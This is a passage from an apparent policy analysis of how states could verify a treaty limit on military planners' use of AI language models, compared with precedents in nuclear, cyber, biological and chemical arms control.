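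The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets are kept in the same place. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty had narrower ones. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

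A program that reports only whether a computer holds a language model would work in much the same way. It would not help verify a limit on what officers ask, because inspectors would have to read the same text that the state needs to keep secret. Unlike a missile factory's records, which show what a state has, a planning staff's requests to a model show what it is thinking of doing, which of the rival's moves it fears and which options it has already ruled out. If, during the collision at sea, a log showed that the staff had asked how to withdraw without losing face, the rival would have good reason to press harder.

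Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements and advise states to keep AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. Moving the servers to another town would keep inspectors out of the headquarters, but the requests sent to the servers would be just as sensitive.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could see everything and report only whether the state had complied. Swiss or Singaporean inspectors might be more welcome in Beijing than Americans, just as Iraq was more willing to admit substitute inspectors to its Agriculture Ministry. Each government would still have to believe that the other had not recruited any of the inspectors, which may be hard because U.S. intelligence used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq.

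Coe and Vaynman argue, against some other scholars, that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. In principle, the UN could have put inspectors in every possible facility at far less cost than a war. This argument is persuasive for uranium enrichment but less so for language models, because the possible facilities include every official's laptop.

A Verifier may also lose access when it most needs it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of its military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA called inspections there "indispensable and urgent" (Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026)). By early June, the only nuclear facility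 its inspectors had visited since that report was the Bushehr power station (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026)).

### Interviews

Interviewers can ask about things that no machine records, such as whether the leader reads the paper written by the model or the one written by the officer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, with strong precedent.

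Iraq provides some of that precedent. One night in 1991 the head of its nuclear programme, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, told Kay's team that Iraq could have built a bomb if it had wanted to, and then explained how. Kay thought that only someone who had done the work could have known the details, and attributed the slip to a physicist's pride. Close questioning that summer also produced a lot of information about the enrichment programme, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA*. But Iraq soon adapted, making its scientists speak Arabic through official translators. When inspectors asked about weapons design that October, the answers were "vague and general", according to an IAEA report to the United Nations.

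The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* concluded that inspectors should be able to question any relevant person without an official observer. But an American planner who spent an hour alone with a Chinese interviewer would alarm the Pentagon even if the planner said nothing improper. The two sides could instead agree on a short list of questions and let a lawyer block any others. Inspectors could ask several officers separately how they had written a recent options paper. Conflicting accounts would give the inspectors something to follow up, but matching accounts would be inconclusive because the officers might have rehearsed them.

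Interviewers also have to find the right people. If five of the 500 staff know about a forbidden model and inspectors question 25 at random, they have about a 23 per cent chance of questioning at least one who knows. If only one in ten of those who know would admit it, the chance of hearing about the model falls to 2.5 per cent. Inspectors would do better to choose the people closest to the leader, whom the host would most want to protect. Some witnesses would sincerely deny using AI, because the advice had lost its AI label before it reached them.

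### Whistleblowers and domestic overseers

Someone who knows of a breach can also report it without waiting for an interview. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel in 1995, and defectors from the Soviet Union exposed a far larger programme there. A treaty could make such disclosures depend less on luck by requiring each state to protect anyone who reported a breach to a joint commission. Each government would then have to let its officials give secrets to a body that included its rival. If the law protected only a statement that a breach had occurred, without details, the report would be safer to make but hard for the commission to check.

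Most governments would prefer such reports to go to their own overseers. An employee of an American intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence, who can pass it through the agency's leadership to the intelligence committees in Congress. These overseers already have security clearances and could read a planning staff's logs without revealing anything to a foreign state. An inspector general could certify each year that the listed offices had used no language model, and a congressional committee could question the officers in private.

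The system has worked less well when a complaint concerned the president. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about a phone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for several weeks. Trump dismissed that inspector general the next year, and in January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen others, including the Pentagon's. A Chinese assessor would have good reason to ask how freely their successors could report that the president's staff had broken a treaty.

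American assessors would have even less confidence in a Chinese certificate. The Communist Party and the armed forces have discipline inspectors with wide powers, but these inspectors answer to the leadership whose staff they would investigate. China also has no opposition party that might gain by exposing a false report. Domestic oversight could therefore help each government stop its own officials from disobeying the rules, but it is little use against a leader who has decided to cheat.

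### What a records law can reach

In January 2025 someone made a freedom of information request for the British minister Peter Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused. Its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that Kyle had used ChatGPT for both personal and official questions, and only the official ones counted as government information. Separating them in the full export would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, which the department equated to 24 hours of work. The department suggested requesting a plain text copy of only the official exchanges. Its *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that it released them on 11 March, four weeks after receiving that request.

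Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant, among other things (City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*). Chatbot answers were apparently treated differently from search histories. Earlier attempts to obtain ministers' search histories had failed because a search was held not to create new information, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*.

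The department looked at whether an exchange concerned official business. A similar rule in a treaty might cover an aide who asks for military options on a personal phone, which inspectors in the office would never see. But someone has to know that the account exists, and the government decides which exchanges are official. Exchanges the user had deleted would probably be missing from the export.

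Records laws protect the secrets that matter here. British departments can withhold information to safeguard national security or defence, and China's disclosure rules exclude state secrets. In the United States, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 keeps a president's records closed to public requests for five years after the president leaves office, and some for up to twelve. A rival might not learn how a crisis paper was written until long after the crisis.

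A rival would probably believe what the Kyle release disclosed, since a press office would have no reason to invent a minister's request for podcast recommendations. It would have much less reason to believe a British government statement that a minister had never consulted a chatbot about a war, because the officials who searched the records would work for that government.

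## How the problem compares with limits on cyber capabilities

Hacking tools pose a similar problem because they are also software that a state can copy in seconds and keep on an ordinary computer. People have proposed limits on them for more than two decades, but no treaty restricts how many a state may hold or what the tools can do. States have been more willing to make promises about how they behave online. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to hack into computers to steal trade secrets for their own companies, and outsiders could partly check whether China was keeping its promise.

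### Why no treaty limits cyber weapons

Arms control often begins with counting weapons, but software is nearly impossible to count. An inspector who watched a state delete an attack program could not tell whether it had kept another copy. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that some programs work only against one target, so even an accurate total would mean little.

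Attack programs also look like defensive ones. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and find weak points, using much the same software as criminals and spies. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) conclude in *Verification in Cyberspace* that finding such a program during an inspection would not prove a breach. Inspectors might not even find it, since a user can encrypt files so that they look like empty space on a drive. An officer could hide a language model in the same way, and a program that searched the computer for model files would probably miss it.

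The most valuable hacking tools would lose their value if a state showed them to a rival. Many depend on a zero-day, a flaw in software that its maker does not yet know about. If a rival's inspectors saw the flaw, their government could protect its computers against it. Inspectors can count missiles, by contrast, without making them less effective. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, adds that states use the same flaws for everyday spying, which they have strong reasons to continue.

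Programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan reason that a state would have to open all its government networks to inspectors, who would then learn how to attack them. The alternative is to spy, but spying on a network requires breaking into it, whereas a satellite only takes pictures. The network's owner cannot tell whether an intruder is checking compliance with a treaty or preparing an attack. A Verifier looking for AI advisers would have the same difficulty. If American hackers entered a Chinese planning staff's network on the night of the collision at sea, China could reasonably fear that they had come to shut it down.

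Reinhold and Reuter look for things inspectors could measure from outside, such as a site's power supply, cooling, network capacity and number of technicians. These might reveal a large new hacking centre, but would not reveal the planning staff's AI system, which needs only two servers. Reinhold and Reuter use a limit of 10 kilowatts per site to illustrate how thresholds go out of date as computers improve. The chips in those two servers already draw less than half of that.

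At the United Nations, states have focused on conduct. A group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including a general commitment to handle software flaws responsibly. A permanent UN forum on the subject was due to start work in 2026. Benincasa notes that the norm on flaws sets no deadlines for disclosing them and does not address whether a state may keep some secret for its spies to use.

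### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The American–Chinese promise followed a threat of sanctions. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that the Obama administration was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials over stolen trade secrets. That would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's first Washington summit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

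Under the terms in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage. Each would promptly answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the answers, and a hotline would handle disputes. The deal did not provide for inspections or cover spying for national security. To prove a breach, an accuser had to show that someone had stolen commercial secrets, that the other government had done it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial.

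American companies could often detect the theft themselves, because the hackers had been inside their networks. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye, a security company that investigated break-ins and monitored its customers' systems, counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. It attributed them to 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, using clues such as the language settings in their software and the hours they worked. The monthly count fell from more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

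However, FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first such charges against another government's staff. Xi was also bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye considered both important factors, along with the public exposure of Chinese hacking in 2013. Some groups may simply have changed targets. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) of a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

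Segal and Laskai offer a less reassuring possibility, that Beijing never meant to stop and was moving the work from noisy army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Companies would then have missed more of the break-ins:

observed break-ins = actual break-ins × share detected

If companies detected 80 per cent of break-ins in April 2014 but only 20 per cent in May 2016, a fall from 70 observed break-ins to five would mean a fall from about 88 actual break-ins to 25. The actual drop would still be large, but it would be 71 per cent rather than the observed 93 per cent.

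Even a complete count of break-ins would not have shown how many violated the promise. FireEye's figures included break-ins at public bodies, and the promise did not forbid spying on governments. The purpose of a theft from a company could also be unclear. In one case, which lasted until March 2016, hackers collected data about navigation software from an American technology company. Such software could help a missile designer or a civilian manufacturer. FireEye acknowledged that such cases were hard to classify without knowing how the thieves used the data.

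### The accusations that followed

By 2018 many Americans thought the hacking was increasing again. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "definitely accelerating" in an interview for *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (Johnson, 2018). In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In December the US Justice Department announced charges against two members of the hacking group APT10 and said the group's activity violated China's commitment. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking also broke a similar promise to Britain, according to SecurityWeek.

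Other official accounts were milder. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that Chinese activity continued, but at lower volumes than before the promise. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or IT and communications firms. China could have defended many of these as ordinary national security spying, which the deal allowed. Defense One (2018) reported that the center's director, William Evanina, told reporters the agreement had produced a "lull" but had not ended the theft. But a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center cites an American assessment that Chinese cyber espionage had returned to its earlier level. It also notes that victims often keep quiet about break-ins to protect their reputations.

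Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued for measuring the harm to American economic interests rather than the number of attacks, because the hackers had become more selective. So although the United States had evidence from its own companies' computers, it still lacked an agreed measure of how far China had broken its commitment.

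### Acts and possessions

With AI advice, the other side would not have even this much evidence. Suppose that after the collision at sea a model recommends sending three more destroyers, and the leader sends them. The rival can see the destroyers, but their movements do not show whether a model suggested sending them, and the leader might have sent them anyway. There is also no victim whose network investigators could examine. Investigators of a break-in know that it happened and have to work out who did it, while a Verifier worried about AI advice knows whose staff to suspect but not whether they broke the limits.

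| Rule | Where the evidence would be | What it would cost to show it |
|---|---|---|
| No hacking to steal trade secrets for companies | On the victim's network, though evidence of the purpose is with the thief | Some embarrassment for the victim |
| No more than an agreed number of hacking tools | On their owner's computers | The value of the tools |
| No asking a language model for military options | In the planning staff's records | The secrecy of its war plans |
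| No language model on listed computers | On those computers | Some exposure of the office and its equipment |

Cyber diplomacy suggests limiting what states do rather than what they possess, because hacking leaves traces on somebody else's network. That approach works poorly for AI advisers, because when a government asks a model for options, the traces stay with that government. The listed-machines clause, which bans possession, is easier to check, but only on computers that inspectors can reach.

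### Ways in which AI advice might be easier to check

AI advice is arguably easier to monitor than hacking. Hundreds of ordinary staff may know that their office uses a model, whereas a government can confine a hacking operation to a small team trained in secrecy. Offices also keep records, while careful hackers delete theirs. And only a few companies make the strongest models.

The number of people who know about a violation is an advantage for verification only if a whole staff is breaking the rule, since a few people close to the leader could probably keep the secret. The threat of leaks might therefore stop a staff from routinely using a forbidden model without stopping the leader and a few aides from using it.

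A planning staff's records are less helpful than they first appear because the government under suspicion holds them, and it can withhold or alter them unless it has already agreed to seal them. By contrast, an American company that suspects a break-in can search its own logs without asking China. More records give a leaker more to copy but don't give the Verifier a right to see them.

Suppliers sometimes reveal what governments are doing, but a staff that downloads a model can avoid depending on a supplier, and it needs to download the model only once. Reinhold and Reuter cite research by the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, which found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. At that rate, a hacking unit would lose about a quarter of its stockpile in five years (1 − 0.943⁵) and have to find or buy replacements, which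 would give outsiders new chances to notice its activity. A model saved before a treaty took effect would still run five years later, although newer ones would probably be much better.

AI advisers are clearly easier to verify in one way, because a state can usually identify its model without making it useless. If a Chinese planning staff used Kimi K2.6, Beijing could tell Washington and even hand over a copy, since anyone can download it. A government could not list its zero-days in the same way. Declared systems are therefore a realistic basis for checking AI advisers, provided the staff's requests remain secret.

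### Which cyber practices would carry over

Contact points would be the easiest cyber measure to apply to AI advisers. A government can tell whether a rival is keeping a promise to reply without inspecting anything, because it knows whether it has received an answer. If a rival's destroyers suddenly turned towards its coast, it could ask whether a software error was responsible. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 could carry such a question, though the answer might be false.

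Incident notification would also carry over to AI advisers, but governments would have less reason to use it. The victim of a cyber break-in may report it to get help. When a model gives bad advice, only the government that received it knows, and a report could reveal how its staff makes plans. The government would be most likely to report the incident if silence seemed more dangerous, for instance if a false warning had already put its forces on alert and the rival had noticed.

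Benincasa mainly proposes that governments disclose more of the software flaws they find, which each can do without a treaty. Something similar might work for AI advisers. A government that found that a popular model exaggerated naval threats could tell the developer, and a correction would benefit all staff using the model. But it might keep quiet if it thought the flaw would mislead only its rival, just as intelligence agencies sometimes keep a zero-day for their own use.

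Norms on conduct are easiest to monitor when the conduct affects the other side. Melanie Sisson proposes that only humans should initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The victim of such an attack could find evidence of it, but probably not of whether a person had started it. A norm that leaders should not rely on unchecked AI advice could still guide a government's own officials, but a rival would have no observable violations to count.

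The methods that put the most pressure on China would not work for limits on AI advisers. FireEye could count break-ins because it had access to the victims' networks, and American prosecutors could charge named hackers because investigators had traced the break-ins to them. Segal and Laskai also wanted sanctions on the Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. When a planning staff secretly consults a model, there is no break-in to trace and no company to sanction for selling a copied product, and the government that benefits holds the evidence.

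## How the problem compares with biological weapons and other dual-use capabilities

Some of the most successful limits in arms control have depended on measuring something physical. Language models and pathogens offer less to measure, though states have banned pathogens as weapons for half a century. Like hacking tools, both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications.

### Counting warheads from outside a canister

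The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three nuclear warheads, but permitted the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, which travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the solution was to measure the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off. These neutrons pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

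In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister while their hosts watched and kept their own records. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open, whatever the readings.

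The wide margin worked because the difference was so large. If all the warheads were alike, three would give off three times as many neutrons as one, a reading 200 per cent above the benchmark. False alarms were easy to settle, since the hosts only had to open a lid. The inspectors also learned little about the permitted missile beyond how many warheads it carried.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, but no measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

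This is a strong objection to any treaty that depends on predicting what an AI will do. It is weaker against the listed-machines clause, because whether a computer holds a particular model is an objective fact, and comparing hashes shows this more precisely than a neutron count could. The crisis clause depends on what a request means, so inspectors would have to read the request to verify compliance, which is equivalent to opening the canister.

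Fujimoto and Benz suggest researching limits on the computing power of military AI, which inspectors could measure. They only hypothesize that computing power is closely linked to military risk. The link seems weak for AI advisers, since two servers would be enough for a planning staff of 500.

### A treaty that bans purposes

The closest legal model for a limit on AI advice is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Whether work is legal therefore depends on its purpose, so a laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A similar clause for AI might let a planning staff use a model for anything except advice on using force.

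The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business while turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed some 30,000 people. Western governments had hints of a secret programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible. The decisive evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to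 Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

Biopreparat suggests that even a large group can keep a secret for years. If 30,000 people worked there for about 16 years before one of them gave a foreign government convincing evidence, the chance that any one person would do so in a given year was roughly:

1 ÷ (30,000 × 16) = 1 in 480,000

Most people in the Soviet weapons programme probably did not know the purpose of their work. If 1,000 did, the chance that any one of them would expose it in a given year would be 1 in 16,000. An equally discreet planning staff of 500 would have about a 3 per cent chance of exposure in a year, far below the 39 per cent in the earlier illustration of a closed society. One case is weak evidence for a rate, and Soviet weapons scientists could rarely travel. Still, a Verifier should not assume that a secret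 shared by hundreds of people will soon come out.

### Three attempts to add verification

In 1992 and 1993, government experts reviewed 21 ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, including declarations, satellite images, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. They found that no single measure could establish compliance but that some combinations would be useful. Several of the measures have counterparts for AI advice, such as interviewing officers and auditing their records, but others have none. For example, no test can show that an officer has read a chatbot's advice in the way that a blood test can show that a worker has had contact with anthrax or received a vaccine against it.

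In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that seemed excessive for civilian work, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for it. Under a 1992 agreement, Britain, the United States and Russia opened non-military sites to one another, and Russian experts toured plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer. Military sites were supposed to follow, but Russia would not open its military laboratories, and the visits collapsed in the mid-1990s.

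Visits could also fail to persuade a government that did not want to be persuaded. Alibek toured American sites for the Soviet side in December 1991. He later wrote that he found no weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

The most ambitious attempt to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was a protocol that members negotiated from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept routine visits, with investigations if another member suspected a breach. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch or deter a state determined to cheat, that it would expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information, and that it could weaken export controls. Supporters argued that the protocol would still have made cheating riskier,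 and some blamed American negotiators for weakening the provisions for visits.

The first two American objections are the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and both would apply to a limit on AI advisers.

A few weeks after the rejection, The New York Times reported that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. The agency wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention, and its purchases apparently raised no alarm. The plant produced only harmless bacteria, and American officials considered the project defensive. A foreign inspector who found it would have had to take their word about its purpose. Similarly, if an officer had asked an AI adviser for invasion plans, an inspector might have to accept the officer's explanation that the request was part of a defensive exercise.

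Fujimoto and Benz blame the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the dual-use nature of biology. They expect it to be even harder to verify limits on military AI, because software is intangible and develops quickly, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But the number of parties and the spread of skills matter less if two governments agree to limits on their own staffs. The governments could check a list of planning offices without inspecting every university and AI company, though they would still face the dual-use problem.

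### The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

American policy appeared to change on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". AI would then be used to carry out inspections instead of being the subject of them. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant" and that specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, though none expects it to close the verification gap alone. The same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, and better analysis of the data would not necessarily show which one a laboratory intended to make.

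Fluegel advised diplomats to treat the speech mainly as a sign that Washington was willing to engage. Little technical detail followed. According to a specialist's account in The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the United States held a lunchtime event at the treaty talks that December instead of submitting a working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

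The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, proposed using AI to help states complete their voluntary annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the other American speakers hardly discussed verification. Russia had blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

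The broader talks continue in a working group that members created in 2022, with a mandate that includes "possible legally binding measures" (Arms Control Association, 2024). In late 2025 the group's draft report included a proposal for a new group to develop ways of checking compliance. After the August 2026 session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a body to review scientific developments, but also continuing disputes over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. When the final session opened in Geneva on 7 December, a path towards stronger verification was still under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027.

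More than fifty years after the ban on biological weapons took effect, a binding inspection system is still not close. This slow progress is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sign a limit on AI advice first and add verification later.

### Why the chemical treaty has inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bases its ban on purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals and quantity thresholds. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some pen inks. A plant that makes or uses more than one tonne of it a year must declare it, and above ten tonnes the plant becomes liable to routine inspection. Each state may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, for research, medicine and protection. Inspectors can compare a plant's stocks and records with its declaration without first deciding what its managers intend.

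Limits on stockpiles are useful for chemical weapons because a large attack takes tonnes of material, but they are much less useful for bacteria, which can multiply quickly. With unlimited food and space, a single bacterium that divided every half hour would produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day (2⁴⁸), so a limit on stored anthrax would do little to stop a state with fermenters from growing more.

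Like bacteria, advice can matter even in small quantities. Five requests may be enough to produce a set of options for a leader, so a weekly cap low enough to prevent this would amount to a ban. Verifying a quantity limit might expose a staff that used models for everything, but not a leader who consulted one on a single night.

Chemical declarations can also be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors then found traces of undeclared agents in Syrian samples, and international investigators later concluded that the government had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

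### Two scales for comparing technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation of why some of these treaties are easier to check than others. They rated 24 military technologies on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs to see more. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be higher for cheap technologies. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing can learn about many others.

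Low distinguishability and high integration together create what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". The Verifier needs close access to detect cheating, and the Prover has good reason to refuse it. States have more room to negotiate when only one of the two conditions holds. For example, military and civilian nuclear programmes can be hard to tell apart, but they are fairly isolated from other activities. States could therefore accept close inspections of nuclear plants without revealing much about their tanks or aircraft.

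The first four ratings below come from Vaynman and Volpe. They left out technologies that only support weapons, so the last row extends their criteria to AI advice.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration: military / civilian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | High | Low / low | Limits, with various kinds of checking |
| Chemicals | Low | Low / high | Ban with inspections |
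| Pathogens since 1953 | Low | Low / high | Ban without verification |
| Cyber tools | Low | High / high | No limits on tools |
| AI advice | Low | High / high | No limits on advice |

In the early 1960s, Soviet long-range missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets because they shared boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets used well-known launch centres, so the United States could agree to limits without inspections. Other scholars attribute this more to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite reports in which American intelligence agencies attributed the change to the rockets themselves. Medium-range missiles like the SS-20 are harder to classify because armed forces used them for more kinds of mission.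 Officials worried that inspectors would see other weapons, which helps explain why the INF Treaty's inspections had an end date.

Chemicals and pathogens both rate low on distinguishability because factories and laboratories can use the same equipment for peaceful and hostile work. Specialised military units handled the weapons, but the civilian industries are enormous. The two technologies therefore get identical ratings, yet Vaynman and Volpe put pathogens in the dead zone and chemicals outside it. Their scales alone cannot explain why chemicals got inspectors and pathogens did not. The most likely explanation is that "low" covers a wide range, since tonnes of a listed ingredient are easier to account for than a vial of a pathogen that can multiply. Politics also mattered, since the United States supported the chemical inspections and rejected the biological protocol.

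Cyber tools rate worse on integration because armed forces use networks for almost everything, so Borghard and Lonergan expected inspectors to learn too much.

AI advice scores low on every part of distinguishability. A military planning staff and a hospital can download the same model from the same website and run it on the same kind of server. Switching the model from translation to war planning takes one new request. Vaynman and Volpe compare military with civilian use, but the crisis clause would also require inspectors to separate permitted from forbidden work within the same military office. That is even harder, because both kinds of work might concern the same ships.

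Military integration should be rated high, though the case is less obvious. Three million Americans may have access to the Pentagon's chatbots, but a treaty might cover only a few nuclear planning offices, which are arguably as isolated as a reactor. The rating is meant to reflect what else an inspector could learn, however. Even if only 20 people use the model, one night's requests from such an office could cover submarines, missiles, allies and the leader's fears, which is enough to justify a high rating.

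Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable" challenges, and they suggest managing behaviour instead. Their evidence for the dead zone is persuasive but covers only five cases, including motor vehicles, for which they list no attempt at an agreement. They also assume that checking AI requires access to its inner workings. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs may eventually let a state prove facts about a declared system while revealing much less, which could shrink the dead zone for declared systems but not for undeclared ones.

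The wording of a limit can also change how a technology compares with others. The listed-machines clause makes AI more like aircraft or tanks, which are easy to recognise but are often kept near other secrets. States have accepted restricted inspections of such weapons.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A biological weapons programme needs laboratories, fermenters and ways to spread the agent, and its product is a weapon. The Soviet programme Biopreparat occupied many sites, so the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek could tell Western governments where to look. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk left victims' graves as evidence, and researchers later showed that most victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. An AI adviser's use may leave much less evidence, because an officer can read its advice aloud and then delete it.

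Sealed records of requests on declared servers could give inspectors of AI advice one advantage over biological inspectors, because a fermenter produces no comparable record of why someone ran it.

The incentives also differ. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the treaty, partly because officials thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. It therefore lost little under an unverified ban, even though the Soviet Union cheated. Both governments now encourage their staffs to use language models. A ban on AI advice would require each to give up something it wants, with less chance of finding out whether the other had complied.

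## Judging compliance from incomplete evidence

No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, as Harack and colleagues point out, so governments have always had to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

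### What counts as a significant breach

The usual American standard is "effective verification". In a speech on the INF Treaty in December 1987, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, explained that this meant the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond. The speech is reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* gives almost the same test, adding that the response should offset the threat.

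Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile on its territory. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators that a secret force would therefore become steadily less reliable.

This reassurance does not apply to AI advisers. A model on a portable drive needs no flight tests, and officers can practise with a similar one at home or on permitted work such as translation. A saved model also would not become less reliable with age.

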